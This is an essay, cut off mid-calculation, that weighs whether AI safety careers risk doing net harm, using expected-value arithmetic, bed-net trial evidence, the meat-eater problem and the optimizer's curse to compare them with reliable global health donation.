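# The risk of doing harm in AI safety careers, compared with more reliable causes

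## The objection and the terms it uses

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Career advisers in the movement often recommend work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, such as the risk that people lose control of very capable AI systems, or that a small group uses those systems to seize power. An AI risk career is a job that someone takes to reduce such risks, whether in research, policy, security, advocacy or support. Critics of the advice object that this work can backfire, meaning that its overall effect can be the opposite of what the person intended. They argue that someone who spends the same years getting malaria nets to families can be far surer of having helped.

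Holden Karnofsky, who works in AI safety, has stated the worry unusually bluntly. In October 2025 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in which the host, Rob Wiblin, asked him how often AI work backfires. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the large funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning one of the few that develop the most capable models. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, which gives him a large financial stake in its success.

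Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be reasonably confident of doing good, with say a 60% chance of a positive effect and a 40% chance of a neutral or harmful one, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky said. He based this on the timescale, since most people who go into AI hope to improve how the future goes over billions of years, and he said anyone who feels confident of managing that is mistaken. He expects that the more considerations people learn about, the closer the chance of having helped will come to "50+ε%", or barely above half. He said people who want a "small-scope, robustly positive impact" should maybe work on farm animal welfare or global poverty instead.

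Wiblin granted that 51/49 sounds realistic on the billion-year view. But looking back from 20, 30 or 50 years on, he put work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), security and the inner workings of models at about 60/40. He added that almost any of this work is overwhelmingly likely to make no difference. The 60/40 must therefore describe only the minority of projects that change something. If, for illustration, 90 projects in 100 changed nothing, six would help and four would do harm. Karnofsky said he would probably agree with 60/40 for goals of smaller scope, but that most people do not enter the field for those.

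*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a June 2026 post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote marks this as a paraphrase, but it is a loose one. Karnofsky did not give that number, though it is close to his remark that work which touches policy has a chance of being negative "approaching 50%". The paraphrase also leaves out the billion-year horizon and counts neutral results as harm, whereas Wiblin's question had grouped neutral and harmful results together. The 49% figure is therefore not his estimate of the harm that a safety researcher will do in the next few decades.

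Wiblin also asked whether doubling the number of people in every branch of AI safety would really be only 51% likely to make things better. Karnofsky thought it would be more likely than that, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. In a simple model, each person independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. With a thousand people, the chance that the total is positive is nearly three in four. With ten thousand, it is about 98%. This result depends heavily on independence, because if everyone in the field shares the same mistaken picture of what would help, adding people adds to the mistake. Each individual also still faces odds close to even, and Karnofsky said that someone picking projects has to "be OK with that downside".

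He still called AI safety "a great cause to work in" and said that AI is probably the most important thing to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, because the sign is so uncertain. He would not tell someone with an outstanding opportunity in global poverty to drop it for mediocre AI work that they disliked. His position at Anthropic makes his views hard to interpret. An employee with a stake in an AI company has little to gain from admitting that safety work might do harm, which lends the admission some credibility. On the other hand, if every option in AI has a nearly 50/50 chance of doing good or harm, a job at a frontier company looks no worse than the rest.

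### Sign, counterfactual effect and expected value

The sign of an action's effect is positive if the action makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, and negative if it makes the world worse. Sign uncertainty means not knowing which. Someone can be uncertain about the size of an effect but sure of its sign. For example, a donor may not know whether a vaccination drive will save forty lives or four hundred, but still be sure that it will save some.

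The words "than it would otherwise have been" refer to the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would happen if they did not. A nurse who treats a thousand patients has a small counterfactual effect on them if an equally good nurse would otherwise have filled the post. Likewise, an engineer who speeds up an AI company does less counterfactual harm if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good the following week.

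Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work increases them. People who worry about AI risk generally want safety to advance faster than capabilities, so if a safety project advances both, it is unclear whether it does more good than harm, even when it achieves its goals.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

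The illustrative career above has a 6% chance of helping, a 4% chance of harming and a 90% chance of changing nothing. If help is worth +10 and harm −10, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If harm is worth −20, the same probabilities give 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. We therefore can't tell from odds of 51/49 or 60/40 alone whether a career is worth choosing, because they leave out how large the good and bad outcomes are.

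### Why career advisers rank AI risk so highly

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. Its guide *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* scores each problem by multiplying its scale, how neglected it is, and how solvable it is. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, not counting future generations. In the guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a broader count of a few thousand people working on the most important AI risks, fewer than the World Health Organization's 8,000 employees. 80,000 Hours concludes in the ranking guide that work on AI risk is "plausibly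 another 100 times" as impactful as work on the best global health programmes, but concedes that progress is much harder to recognise in AI than in global health.

The objection builds on that concession. The factor of 100 is based mostly on how much is at stake and how few people are there to influence it, and both would magnify a mistake as readily as a success. 80,000 Hours answers a related worry, that a person might achieve little in AI when they could have done a great deal of good somewhere more certain. It replies that the world will be better off if some people take the bet, so that together they have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe. This seems largely right as a reply to the fear of wasted effort, but it does not automatically answer the fear of doing harm, because a harmful career sets back the common effort rather than just failing to advance it.

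### The objection in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. An AI risk career has a substantial chance of doing net harm.
2. Some other careers, for example in global health, are reliably beneficial.
3. A chance of harm should lower a career's ranking by more than its possible upside makes up for.
4. So many people who now plan AI risk careers should choose the other careers.

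The four-step objection combines two complaints that people often make separately. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, has one entry for unintended consequences, such as drawing more people into capabilities research or worsening a race, and another for opportunity cost, the claim that some other problem is more pressing. The wiki's writer finds every entry weak except opportunity cost. The objection needs both. If AI work can backfire but there is no better alternative, the right response is to do it more carefully. A better alternative would be reason enough to switch, and the role of the risk of harm is to explain why another cause would be better when so much is at stake in AI. The objection also grants that AI is dangerous. People who think AI will be safe by default, or that human-level AI is impossible, have a different and simpler reason to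 work on something else.

The word "net" in premise 1 is easy to pass over. Nearly all ambitious work has some bad side effects, and listing them does not show that they outweigh the good. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collects most of the routes by which they might:

- Safety research can make AI systems more capable and so bring dangerous ones sooner.
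- People who enter the field because they worry about AI can go on to found frontier AI companies, or to strengthen them.
- Safety work can lend those companies credibility, or leave people thinking that a problem is solved when it is not.
- Policy work and advocacy can set off races between states, turn part of the public against the cause, or concentrate power in too few hands.
- Success could itself turn out badly, if the humans who stay in control are worse than the AI would have been, or if the AI systems under control have interests of their own that matter.

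Schmied guesses, with little confidence, that the chance AI safety has been net positive so far is "maybe 60%". Wiblin's number is similar, but it applies to the kind of project a person might join now, while Schmied is judging the whole field to date. All of these figures, including Karnofsky's, are personal judgements and are not based on a tally of past projects.

Premise 2 may well be the safest of the four over a few years or decades, but Karnofsky denies it for the longest view. He said that if a malaria net is judged by its effects on all future generations, its chance of doing good rather than harm is also "very close to 50/50". An objector therefore has to judge both careers over the same period. Crediting the net with the children it saves this decade, while blaming the AI researcher for everything that might go wrong over the next billion years, biases the comparison in the objector's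 favour. A fair comparison still leaves some difference. Almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, Karnofsky pointed out, some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever a person is trying to do. Even over the few decades Wiblin considers, which is a more favourable horizon, 60/40 odds are far from reliable.

### Three meanings of the third premise

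Most of the dispute is about premise 3, and people who endorse it do not all mean the same thing.

Some people who make the objection mean only that possible harm lowers a career's expected value. They argue that when the bad outcomes are counted honestly, the AI career has a lower expected value than the alternative. This version doesn't depend on any special moral principle, but it does depend on estimates of how likely and how large the harms and benefits are. A chance of harm always lowers the expected value of an AI career, but whether it falls below that of a career in global health depends on those estimates. Someone who shares Karnofsky's odds but thinks that the good outcomes are much larger than the bad ones can accept everything the objection says about the risk of backfiring and still choose AI.

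Others think harm deserves extra weight, beyond its size and probability. They might be averse to the risk that their life's work achieves nothing or makes things worse, which philosophers call difference-making risk aversion. Or they might think that causing a harm is morally worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. On either view, a person can reasonably turn down the AI career even if they agree that it has the higher expected value, so better estimates alone might not change their mind.

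The most radical version of the objection is that nobody can judge whether the work does more good than harm. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to say whether the total consequences of one act are better than those of another. Anthony DiGiovanni, introducing a collection of remarks on backfire in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the bad effects against the good precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* makes a similar case that the work could prevent extinction or perpetuate astronomical suffering, and that there are no reliable estimates of how probable each outcome is. Karnofsky's position is different, because a chance slightly above one half is still a probability, and with stakes this large a small margin can be worth a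 great deal. Someone who refuses to name any probability cannot use that margin to defend an AI career, and cannot cite a 49% chance of harm against one either. They also need to explain why the distant effects of malaria nets are any easier to judge.

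## How reliably global health work does good

People usually take for granted the objection's second premise, that some careers reliably do good. We can test it over the next few decades because global health has unusually good records.

People who call an intervention robustly good usually mean that it has worked consistently in many trials and that few steps separate the spending from the benefit. They also tend to mean that someone would notice if it failed, and that failure would waste money but not cause a disaster. The size of the benefit can still be uncertain.

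Some global health programmes are less reliable than they look. From the 1970s, UNICEF and the government of Bangladesh encouraged villagers to drink from shallow tubewells instead of ponds and rivers, which spread diarrhoeal disease. Much of the groundwater contained natural arsenic, which nobody routinely tested for. Scientists recognised the problem only in the 1990s, when tens of millions of people were drinking contaminated water. The wells probably also protected many children from diarrhoea, so it is debatable whether they did more harm than good. Although there were few steps between installing a well and providing clean water, the failure stayed hidden because arsenic takes years to cause cancer.

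### The trials of bed nets

Insecticide-treated bed nets have much better evidence behind them. A net keeps mosquitoes away from people while they sleep, and the insecticide kills or repels the insects. Cochrane, a medical review organisation, updated the main summary of the trials, *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, in 2018. It covers 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants. Researchers compared treated nets with no nets in twelve of the trials and with untreated nets in the other eleven.

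Five of the trials, with about 200,000 participants, compared child deaths with and without treated nets. Nets cut deaths from all causes by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), or 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected (interval 3.6 to 7.6). A count of malaria deaths alone would miss children who escaped malaria but died of something else. Nets also nearly halved mild cases of the deadliest form of malaria. The evidence that treated nets save more lives than untreated ones is much weaker. It comes from two trials, and the interval runs from a 64% reduction in deaths to a 23% increase.

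All these trials took place between 1987 and 2001, and many mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide. The Cochrane reviewers judged that resistance was not a strong enough reason to downgrade the evidence. The figure of 5.6 lives is also dated because it implies that about 33 in every 1,000 unprotected children died each year. Where fewer children die, the same percentage cut in deaths saves fewer lives.

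A new trial that left half the villages without nets would be hard to justify, so recent evidence comes mostly from ordinary campaigns. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted*, discussed household surveys from many countries in which child deaths fell as net ownership spread. But Cogneau and Rossi (2019), in *Malaria Control and Infant Mortality in Africa*, used surveys from 16 countries and found no evidence that nets improved infant survival in cities, or in rural areas with little malaria. This is to be expected, since nets only prevent malaria, but it means that nets sent to such places do very little.

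The newest evidence comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where provinces hand out nets at different times. GiveWell used this as a natural experiment to check its own past grants. In *Podcast Episode 29* (2026), its researchers report that campaigns cut children's risk of death by around a quarter. GiveWell has an obvious interest in that result, but it hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and intends to submit it for peer review, according to its page *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The same survey data showed that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign but only about 20% did after three years, so GiveWell is paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

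### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) estimates that its grants for mosquito nets in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. The equivalent figures are $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. GiveWell weights these averages by the size of each grant and rounds them up to the nearest $500.

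A net costs only a few dollars, so these numbers can seem surprisingly high. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through an example for Uganda:

1. Delivering a net costs $4.25. Families use about 63% of the nets, each net in use covers 1.8 people, and 17% of the population is under five. It therefore costs about $22 to get one more young child under a net.
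2. A grant of $1 million covers about 45,000 young children for two years, or roughly 90,000 child-years of protection.
3. Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it worsens would kill 0.64% of these children each year. Nets cut that by 51%, which prevents about 290 deaths, at $3,400 each.
4. Other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the impact by 32% to allow for this, which brings the cost to about $5,000 per death averted.

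The last step is an estimate of the counterfactual effect, and it accounts for most of the gap between the simple answer and the final one. The death rate in step 3 is also very uncertain. The middle half of the GiveWell staff's range is 0.3% to 0.9%. Changing only the death rate within that range gives a final cost between about $3,600 and about $10,700, but every value still gives a benefit.

In the latest large estimate, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) predicts that the $276 million DRC grant will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The money will help to deliver 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million, the number it thinks people would not otherwise receive. GiveWell also warns that such a large gift might lead other funders to cut their own spending on malaria, and that the extra campaigns might overburden the national malaria programme.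 The grant could backfire in these ways, but the effects would have to be extreme to cancel the whole benefit. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers in general "extremely rough".

### The intervention and the career

All this evidence is about nets, whereas the premise is about careers. A donor pays for more of a service that researchers have already tested. Someone who works in global health changes how well an organisation does its job, and no trial measures that.

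The grant supports 31 net campaigns and averts about 2,200 deaths in each, on average. If the manager of one campaign in the DRC is slightly better than the person who would otherwise have had the job, and the campaign saves 2% more lives as a result, the manager's counterfactual effect is about 43 lives saved. If the manager is slightly worse and the campaign saves 2% fewer, the effect is about 43 lives lost. The campaign does a lot of good either way, but nobody will ever compare the manager with the alternative hire to find out whether the manager's own contribution was positive or negative.

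Researchers and founders face a wider range of outcomes than donors. A researcher might run the trial that changes a country's policy, or spend a decade on a treatment that doesn't work. A founder might start another charity like New Incentives, which runs the vaccination payments and is one of the four charities that GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* recommends, or might draw money and staff away from something better. These careers may well have a higher expected value than donating, but they are less reliable.

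Premise 2 is therefore most secure for people who donate, which they can do from any job that pays enough and does little harm itself. This weakens the objection slightly, because the evidence for nets does not apply to every job in global health. It also means that people with no talent for running health programmes can choose the alternative.

### Births and population

Even a proven intervention has side effects, and an old worry about saving lives is that a larger population will have to share limited resources. GiveWell commissioned a review of the question, *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman, 2014). Parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. A mother whose baby survives can also keep breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy. But malaria control can increase births, because a woman without malaria is more likely to carry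 a pregnancy to term.

Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell by 3.4 while child deaths per woman fell by 1.6. Roodman attributes part of the fall in births to education, contraception and rising incomes, so he rejects the inference that each life saved prevents two births. He concludes that where families are heading towards two children or fewer, saving one child leads parents to have about one fewer birth, so the population hardly changes. Where couples do little to limit family size, as in Niger and Mali, he thinks the reduction is more like a half or a third of a birth, so each child saved adds between a half and two-thirds of a person to the population in the short run.

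Families in the DRC are still large, so GiveWell's biggest grant probably increases the population, though GiveWell points out that faster population growth does not necessarily lower living standards. Population growth might reduce the benefit of saving a life, but nothing in these estimates suggests that it makes saving a life harmful overall.

### Farmed animals

The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that saving people or raising their incomes may increase animal suffering, because people eat animals and many of those animals live badly on factory farms. Plant (2022) argues in *The Meat Eater Problem* that anyone who thinks eating meat is wrong because of animal suffering should take seriously the possibility that saving a stranger does more harm than good. *The meat eater problem*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, cites an estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly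 poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, but warns against taking the estimate literally.

Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, estimated that the suffering the average person caused to farmed birds, fish and shrimp in 2022 was 15.5 times as great as that person's own happiness. For Nigeria, where GiveWell funds a lot of work, the ratio was 2.3.

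The Nigerian result depends heavily on how much weight animals get. Grilo treats a year of a farmed bird's life as bad enough to cancel three-quarters of a year of healthy human life, based on industrially farmed chickens in every country. About half of the Nigerian total comes from shrimp, at four per person. Leaving out the shrimp lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.1, and counting every animal, shrimp included, for a tenth as much lowers it to about 0.2. A high estimate of how much shrimp can suffer raises it to 45. Grilo is not confident that saving lives is harmful overall, and accepts that the people these charities help probably eat fewer animals than the average Nigerian.

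The argument is also weaker where saving children lowers birth rates. If each child saved adds only half to two-thirds of a person to the population, the Nigerian ratio drops to between 1.2 and 1.5, provided we count the saved child's life in full and do not count the missing births as a loss. Where each child saved leads to one fewer birth, the harm to animals almost disappears.

A GiveWell employee, replying to Grilo in a personal capacity, put much less weight on animals and rejected any moral weights that would make it bad to save children. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning. The disagreement is mostly about values, so more data on diets would not settle it. For someone who shares Grilo's moral weights, it is uncertain whether saving lives does more good than harm.

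According to Grilo's figures, that person could offset the harm done by an average Nigerian with about 50 cents a year in donations to campaigns against cages for hens. Over 60 years this comes to less than $30, which adds little to the $5,500 it costs to save a life through nets.

The remedy assumes that the campaigns work. Karnofsky named farm animal welfare alongside global poverty as a place to look for robustly positive impact, but the evidence for it is thinner. Campaigners press food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A pledge helps only if the company keeps it, farmers convert their barns and the hens are better off. In the United States, the share of laying hens that were cage-free rose from about 10% in 2016 to about 40% by 2024. State laws explain part of the rise, though, and some companies missed or postponed their deadlines. Open Philanthropy describes the wider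 record of farm animal advocacy as mixed. Large harms seem unlikely, but researchers have not tested these campaigns as thoroughly as bed nets.

### A benchmark career

A donor who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years gives $400,000 in today's money. The number of lives this saves depends on the cost per life saved.

That cost may rise. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, and as it grows it has to fund less cost-effective grants. It now accepts grants that it rates as low as 6 times its benchmark, the value of giving cash to people in poverty. It rates the DRC grant at about 16 times. A grant rated at 6 times with a similar mix of benefits would save a life for about $11,000.

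| Cost per life saved | Basis | Lives saved by $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | Vitamin A supplements, 2022–2024 average | 114 |
| $4,100 | DRC net grant, 2026 | 97 |
| $5,500 | Nets, 2022–2024 average | 73 |
| $11,000 | A grant that only just meets GiveWell's current bar | 36 |

An estimate of $5,500 per life saved is a sensible central one, and slightly more cautious than GiveWell's results for 2025. GiveWell reports that it directed $427 million that year and expected to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The benchmark is therefore about 70 lives saved over a career, with a plausible range of 35 to 115. A donor who gives $5,000 a year would save about half as many.

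## What a chance of doing harm does to expected value

A donor who gives steadily to the best global health charities saves about 70 lives over a career. To compare that with a career that might save far more people or might make things worse, we need to put both on the same scale. Suppose an AI risk career has a probability p of helping, by an amount B, and a probability q of doing harm, by an amount H. The rest of the time it changes nothing. Its expected value is:

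EV = pB − qH

If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, H equals B and the formula becomes (p − q)B. A career with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm then has an expected value of only 2% of B. With chances of 60% and 40%, it is 20% of B.

### How large the upside has to be

Suppose a career in global health saves 200 lives, nearly three times as many as the donor saves. This number and all the inputs below are illustrative. An AI career with 51/49 odds beats it only if 0.02 × B is more than 200, so the upside must exceed 10,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by 1.25 in a million would save 10,000 lives in expectation. At 60/40, the upside only has to exceed 1,000 lives, which is equivalent to cutting that chance by one in eight million.

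This assumes that every career has some effect. If nine careers in ten change nothing, as in the earlier illustration, p and q are both ten times smaller, and the upside has to be ten times larger.

| Odds of helping or harming | Careers with any effect | Share of upside kept | Upside needed to beat 200 lives | Equivalent cut in the chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | All | 20% | 1,000 lives | 0.125 in a million |
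| 51/49 | All | 2% | 10,000 lives | 1.25 in a million |
| 60/40 | One in ten | 2% | 10,000 lives | 1.25 in a million |
| 51/49 | One in ten | 0.2% | 100,000 lives | 12.5 in a million |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, wrote in a comment on Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) that it is "very hard to end up neutral", because even worthless research distracts people. If he is right, many of the careers that seem to have no effect are slightly harmful, which raises q without raising p.

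The harm might also be larger than the benefit. If H is twice B, 60/40 odds give a negative expected value, as in the earlier example. A larger benefit doesn't make it positive, because the harm grows in proportion. In general, the career has a positive expected value only if p/q is greater than H/B. If H is twice B and every career does either good or harm, p has to be above two-thirds.

One reason to expect harms to be larger than benefits is that a low risk can rise further than it can fall. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, nobody can cut it by more than five percentage points, but a terrible mistake could raise it by much more. This matters less for an ordinary career, which might move the risk by a few millionths in either direction, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that the possible harm and benefit are the same size.

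### The reply from the size of the stakes

Defenders of AI careers can point out that these break-even numbers are tiny. Karnofsky ended his 80,000 Hours interview by urging listeners to look for work in the field, even at odds of "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". If the careers guide's factor of 100 over the best global health programmes counts only the upside, 51/49 odds reduce it to 2 and 60/40 odds reduce it to 20, so AI work still has the higher expected value.

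Other estimates of the upside are larger. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. In its simplest model, where each additional worker achieves less than the one before, one more career averts 49 microdooms. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving about 392,000 lives. At 51/49, the expected benefit falls to about 7,800 lives, which is still 39 times as many as the global health career saves. The models are "extremely naive and simple", according to the post, and assume a risk from AI of more than 20%. But even if the estimate were 30 times too high, the AI safety career would still save more lives in expectation.

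The expected value formula already counts every harm at its full size, so someone who accepts numbers like these and still prefers global health needs a separate argument for giving harm extra weight.

Some estimates leave out harm. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, calculated in a post that becoming an AI safety researcher was worth as much as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The figure is unreliable because, as Hazem later found, a key input had no source. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply. Michael Dickens, who writes about which causes to fund, commented that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm.

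Hazem suggested adding a 90% chance that safety work reduces the risk and a 10% chance that it increases it by the same amount. This would keep 80% of the value, so $5 million would become $4 million. At Karnofsky's odds, it would become $100,000, which some well-paid professionals could donate. Even if Hazem's other inputs were perfect, the choice between AI safety work and donating could therefore depend on the chance of doing harm, which the original model left out.

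### How far the reply holds

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion holds only if p is greater than q. With an upside of 392,000 lives, 51/49 odds give an expected gain of about 7,800 lives and 49/51 odds give an expected loss of the same size, so a mistake of two percentage points can reverse the result. Larger stakes don't make the conclusion safer, because they magnify the loss too. With stakes this high, the AI career has a higher expected value than the global health career if p is 50.03%, but a lower one if p is 50.02%.

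Uncertainty about p does not by itself change the expected value. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 47% or 55% can use the average, 51%, and get the same result as if they were certain of it. Errors in p bias the estimate only when they tend to be too high or tend to be too low.

A single value of p can also mislead if the chance of helping depends on how much is at stake. Suppose that the future is equally likely to be small or large, and that 100 times as much is at stake in the large one. If an AI career has a 70% chance of helping in the small future but only a 45% chance in the large one, its average chance of helping is 57.5%. But its expected value is a gain of 0.4 units in the small future and a loss of 10 in the large one, which average to a loss of 4.8.

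Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran into this problem with its *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, published in 2023. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and it allows for the possibility that an AI project backfires. When the researchers included the long-term future, 150,000 simulated outcomes were too few to show whether work on existential risk had a positive or negative expected value, and the answer changed from run to run. With billions of simulations the answer became stable, and such work had a higher expected value than the alternatives. But the researchers had assumed that the chance of backfiring was unrelated to how fast humanity might spread through space. They wrote that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value might be "massively negative", though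 they did not claim to have found such a link.

### Why people overestimate their chance of helping

There are good reasons to think that estimates of p are usually too high, one of which is purely statistical. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased, because the option they choose tends to be one they have overestimated.

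For example, suppose someone is considering ten AI roles, each with a 50% chance of helping and a 50% chance of doing harm. They estimate each role's chance of helping separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest of ten such estimates is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, which here is 7.7 points. The most promising role will therefore appear, on average, to have about a 58% chance of helping, although its real chance is 50%. With only three roles, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations, and the best role appears to have about a 54% chance of helping.

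The effect does not depend on the roles being equally good, as Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If someone picks role X and role Y is really the best, X's estimate must be at least as high as Y's, and X's true value can't be higher than Y's. X's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as Y's. Since Y's error averages zero, X's error must average zero or more.

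Real differences between the roles reduce the overestimate, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler corrected the paper in 2007 after a reader spotted an error in their simulation. If the three roles really have chances of 45%, 50% and 55%, the person picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 2.7 points, rather than the 1.1 points implied by the uncorrected paper.

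The overestimate also shrinks if the errors are all alike. Someone who is equally overoptimistic about every AI role will still rank the roles correctly. But the shared error remains when they compare AI with global health, which is the comparison that matters for the objection.

People also have motives for believing that their work helps. Someone who has spent years in AI safety has friends, a salary and a reputation that depend on the work being worthwhile. Karnofsky said that people, himself included, will always be "prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are". Selection adds to this bias, because people who conclude that the work is harmful tend to leave or never join. Those who remain, and who advise newcomers, are disproportionately those who rated its value highly. A similar bias, known as the unilateralist's curse, affects any group in which each member can act alone.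 People can also have motives to exaggerate the harm, for example if they would rather not retrain or if they dislike the people in the field.

### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what a person would have believed before doing the analysis. When both the errors and the true values follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

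corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The noisier the estimates are compared with the real differences between options, the smaller α is and the closer the answer moves to the prior.

Suppose someone estimates their chance of helping at 60%, with a typical error of six points. Their prior is 50%, and they think the true chances for different roles typically differ from it by only two points. The typical error is three times that spread, so α is 1/(1 + 3²), or 0.1, and the corrected chance is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 50% = 51%. The career's expected value falls from 20% of its upside to 2%, so the upside needed to beat 200 lives rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

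With estimates this noisy, the answer depends mostly on the prior. A prior of exactly 50% can weaken the case for an AI career but cannot make its expected value negative, while a lower prior can. If the prior is 48%, the same person's corrected chance is 49.2%, and the career does more harm than good on average. If the prior is 52%, the corrected chance is 52.8%, and an upside of about 3,600 lives is enough.

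People can reasonably disagree about what the prior should be. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that people have some ability to tell what is beneficial, which would put the prior above 50%. Dickens argued in his comment on Hazem's post that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding it up, which would make the prior lower. The record of past safety work is therefore better evidence for a prior than anyone's confidence in their own plans. The prior should also count for more over longer periods. In *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities says that someone who updates this way may give less weight to estimates of more distant effects, because those estimates are more uncertain.

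The curse can also distort the choice between causes. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the noisy options are more likely to come out on top by luck. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried about this in comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the person choosing isn't necessarily making a bad decision, only expecting too much from it, which is true when all the estimates are equally reliable.

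In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects to test the effect. The true benefits of all 30 came from the same distribution, with a spread of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. Choosing the project with the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Funding the grounded project with the highest estimate instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

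In this simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded project and 50 for a speculative one. After titotal made this correction, a grounded project had the highest estimate 90% of the time, and the choice between the two types was right about 75% of the time.

This does not show that global health beats AI, because Titotal gave both types of project the same range of true benefits, and defenders of AI careers think that the best AI work does vastly more good than any health programme. If the true effects of AI careers vary four times as much as those of health careers, errors in estimating them can also be four times as large without requiring an extra discount. But a wider range of true effects would include larger harms as well as larger benefits, so this reply does not help to show that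 p is greater than q.

Estimates in global health need shrinking too, because GiveWell picks the best-looking options from a long list. It does not explicitly correct for the curse, for reasons that don't fully convince titotal, but it does discount weak evidence. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, and the evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. A similar discount would cut the estimate for the global health career from 200 lives to 26. The discount should be much smaller for programmes backed by many trials.

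Nobody knows the right spreads to put into the formula for AI careers. People never observe the true effects, so they have to guess how much of the variation in their estimates is error. Titotal notes that a badly chosen correction could make the estimates worse. But leaving out the correction means assuming that the estimates contain no error, which is certainly wrong.

### Learning the sign and leaving

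People can learn as they work and change jobs, but the calculation so far has treated a career as a single decision. The option to stop raises the expected value of starting, because it prevents some of the bad outcomes while preserving the good ones.

In a simplified example, a career has two equal halves. An AI job has a 51% chance of saving 2,500 lives in each half and a 49% chance of causing 2,500 deaths in each half. The outcome is the same in both halves. A job in global health saves 100 lives in each half. If the person stays in the AI job throughout and never learns which kind it is, its expected value is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 lives, half of the 200 saved by the global health job.

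Now suppose that at the halfway point they find out for certain, and move to global health if the AI job is harmful:

1. The first half is worth 0.02 × 2,500 = 50 lives.
2. There is a 51% chance that they stay and save another 2,500, which contributes 1,275.
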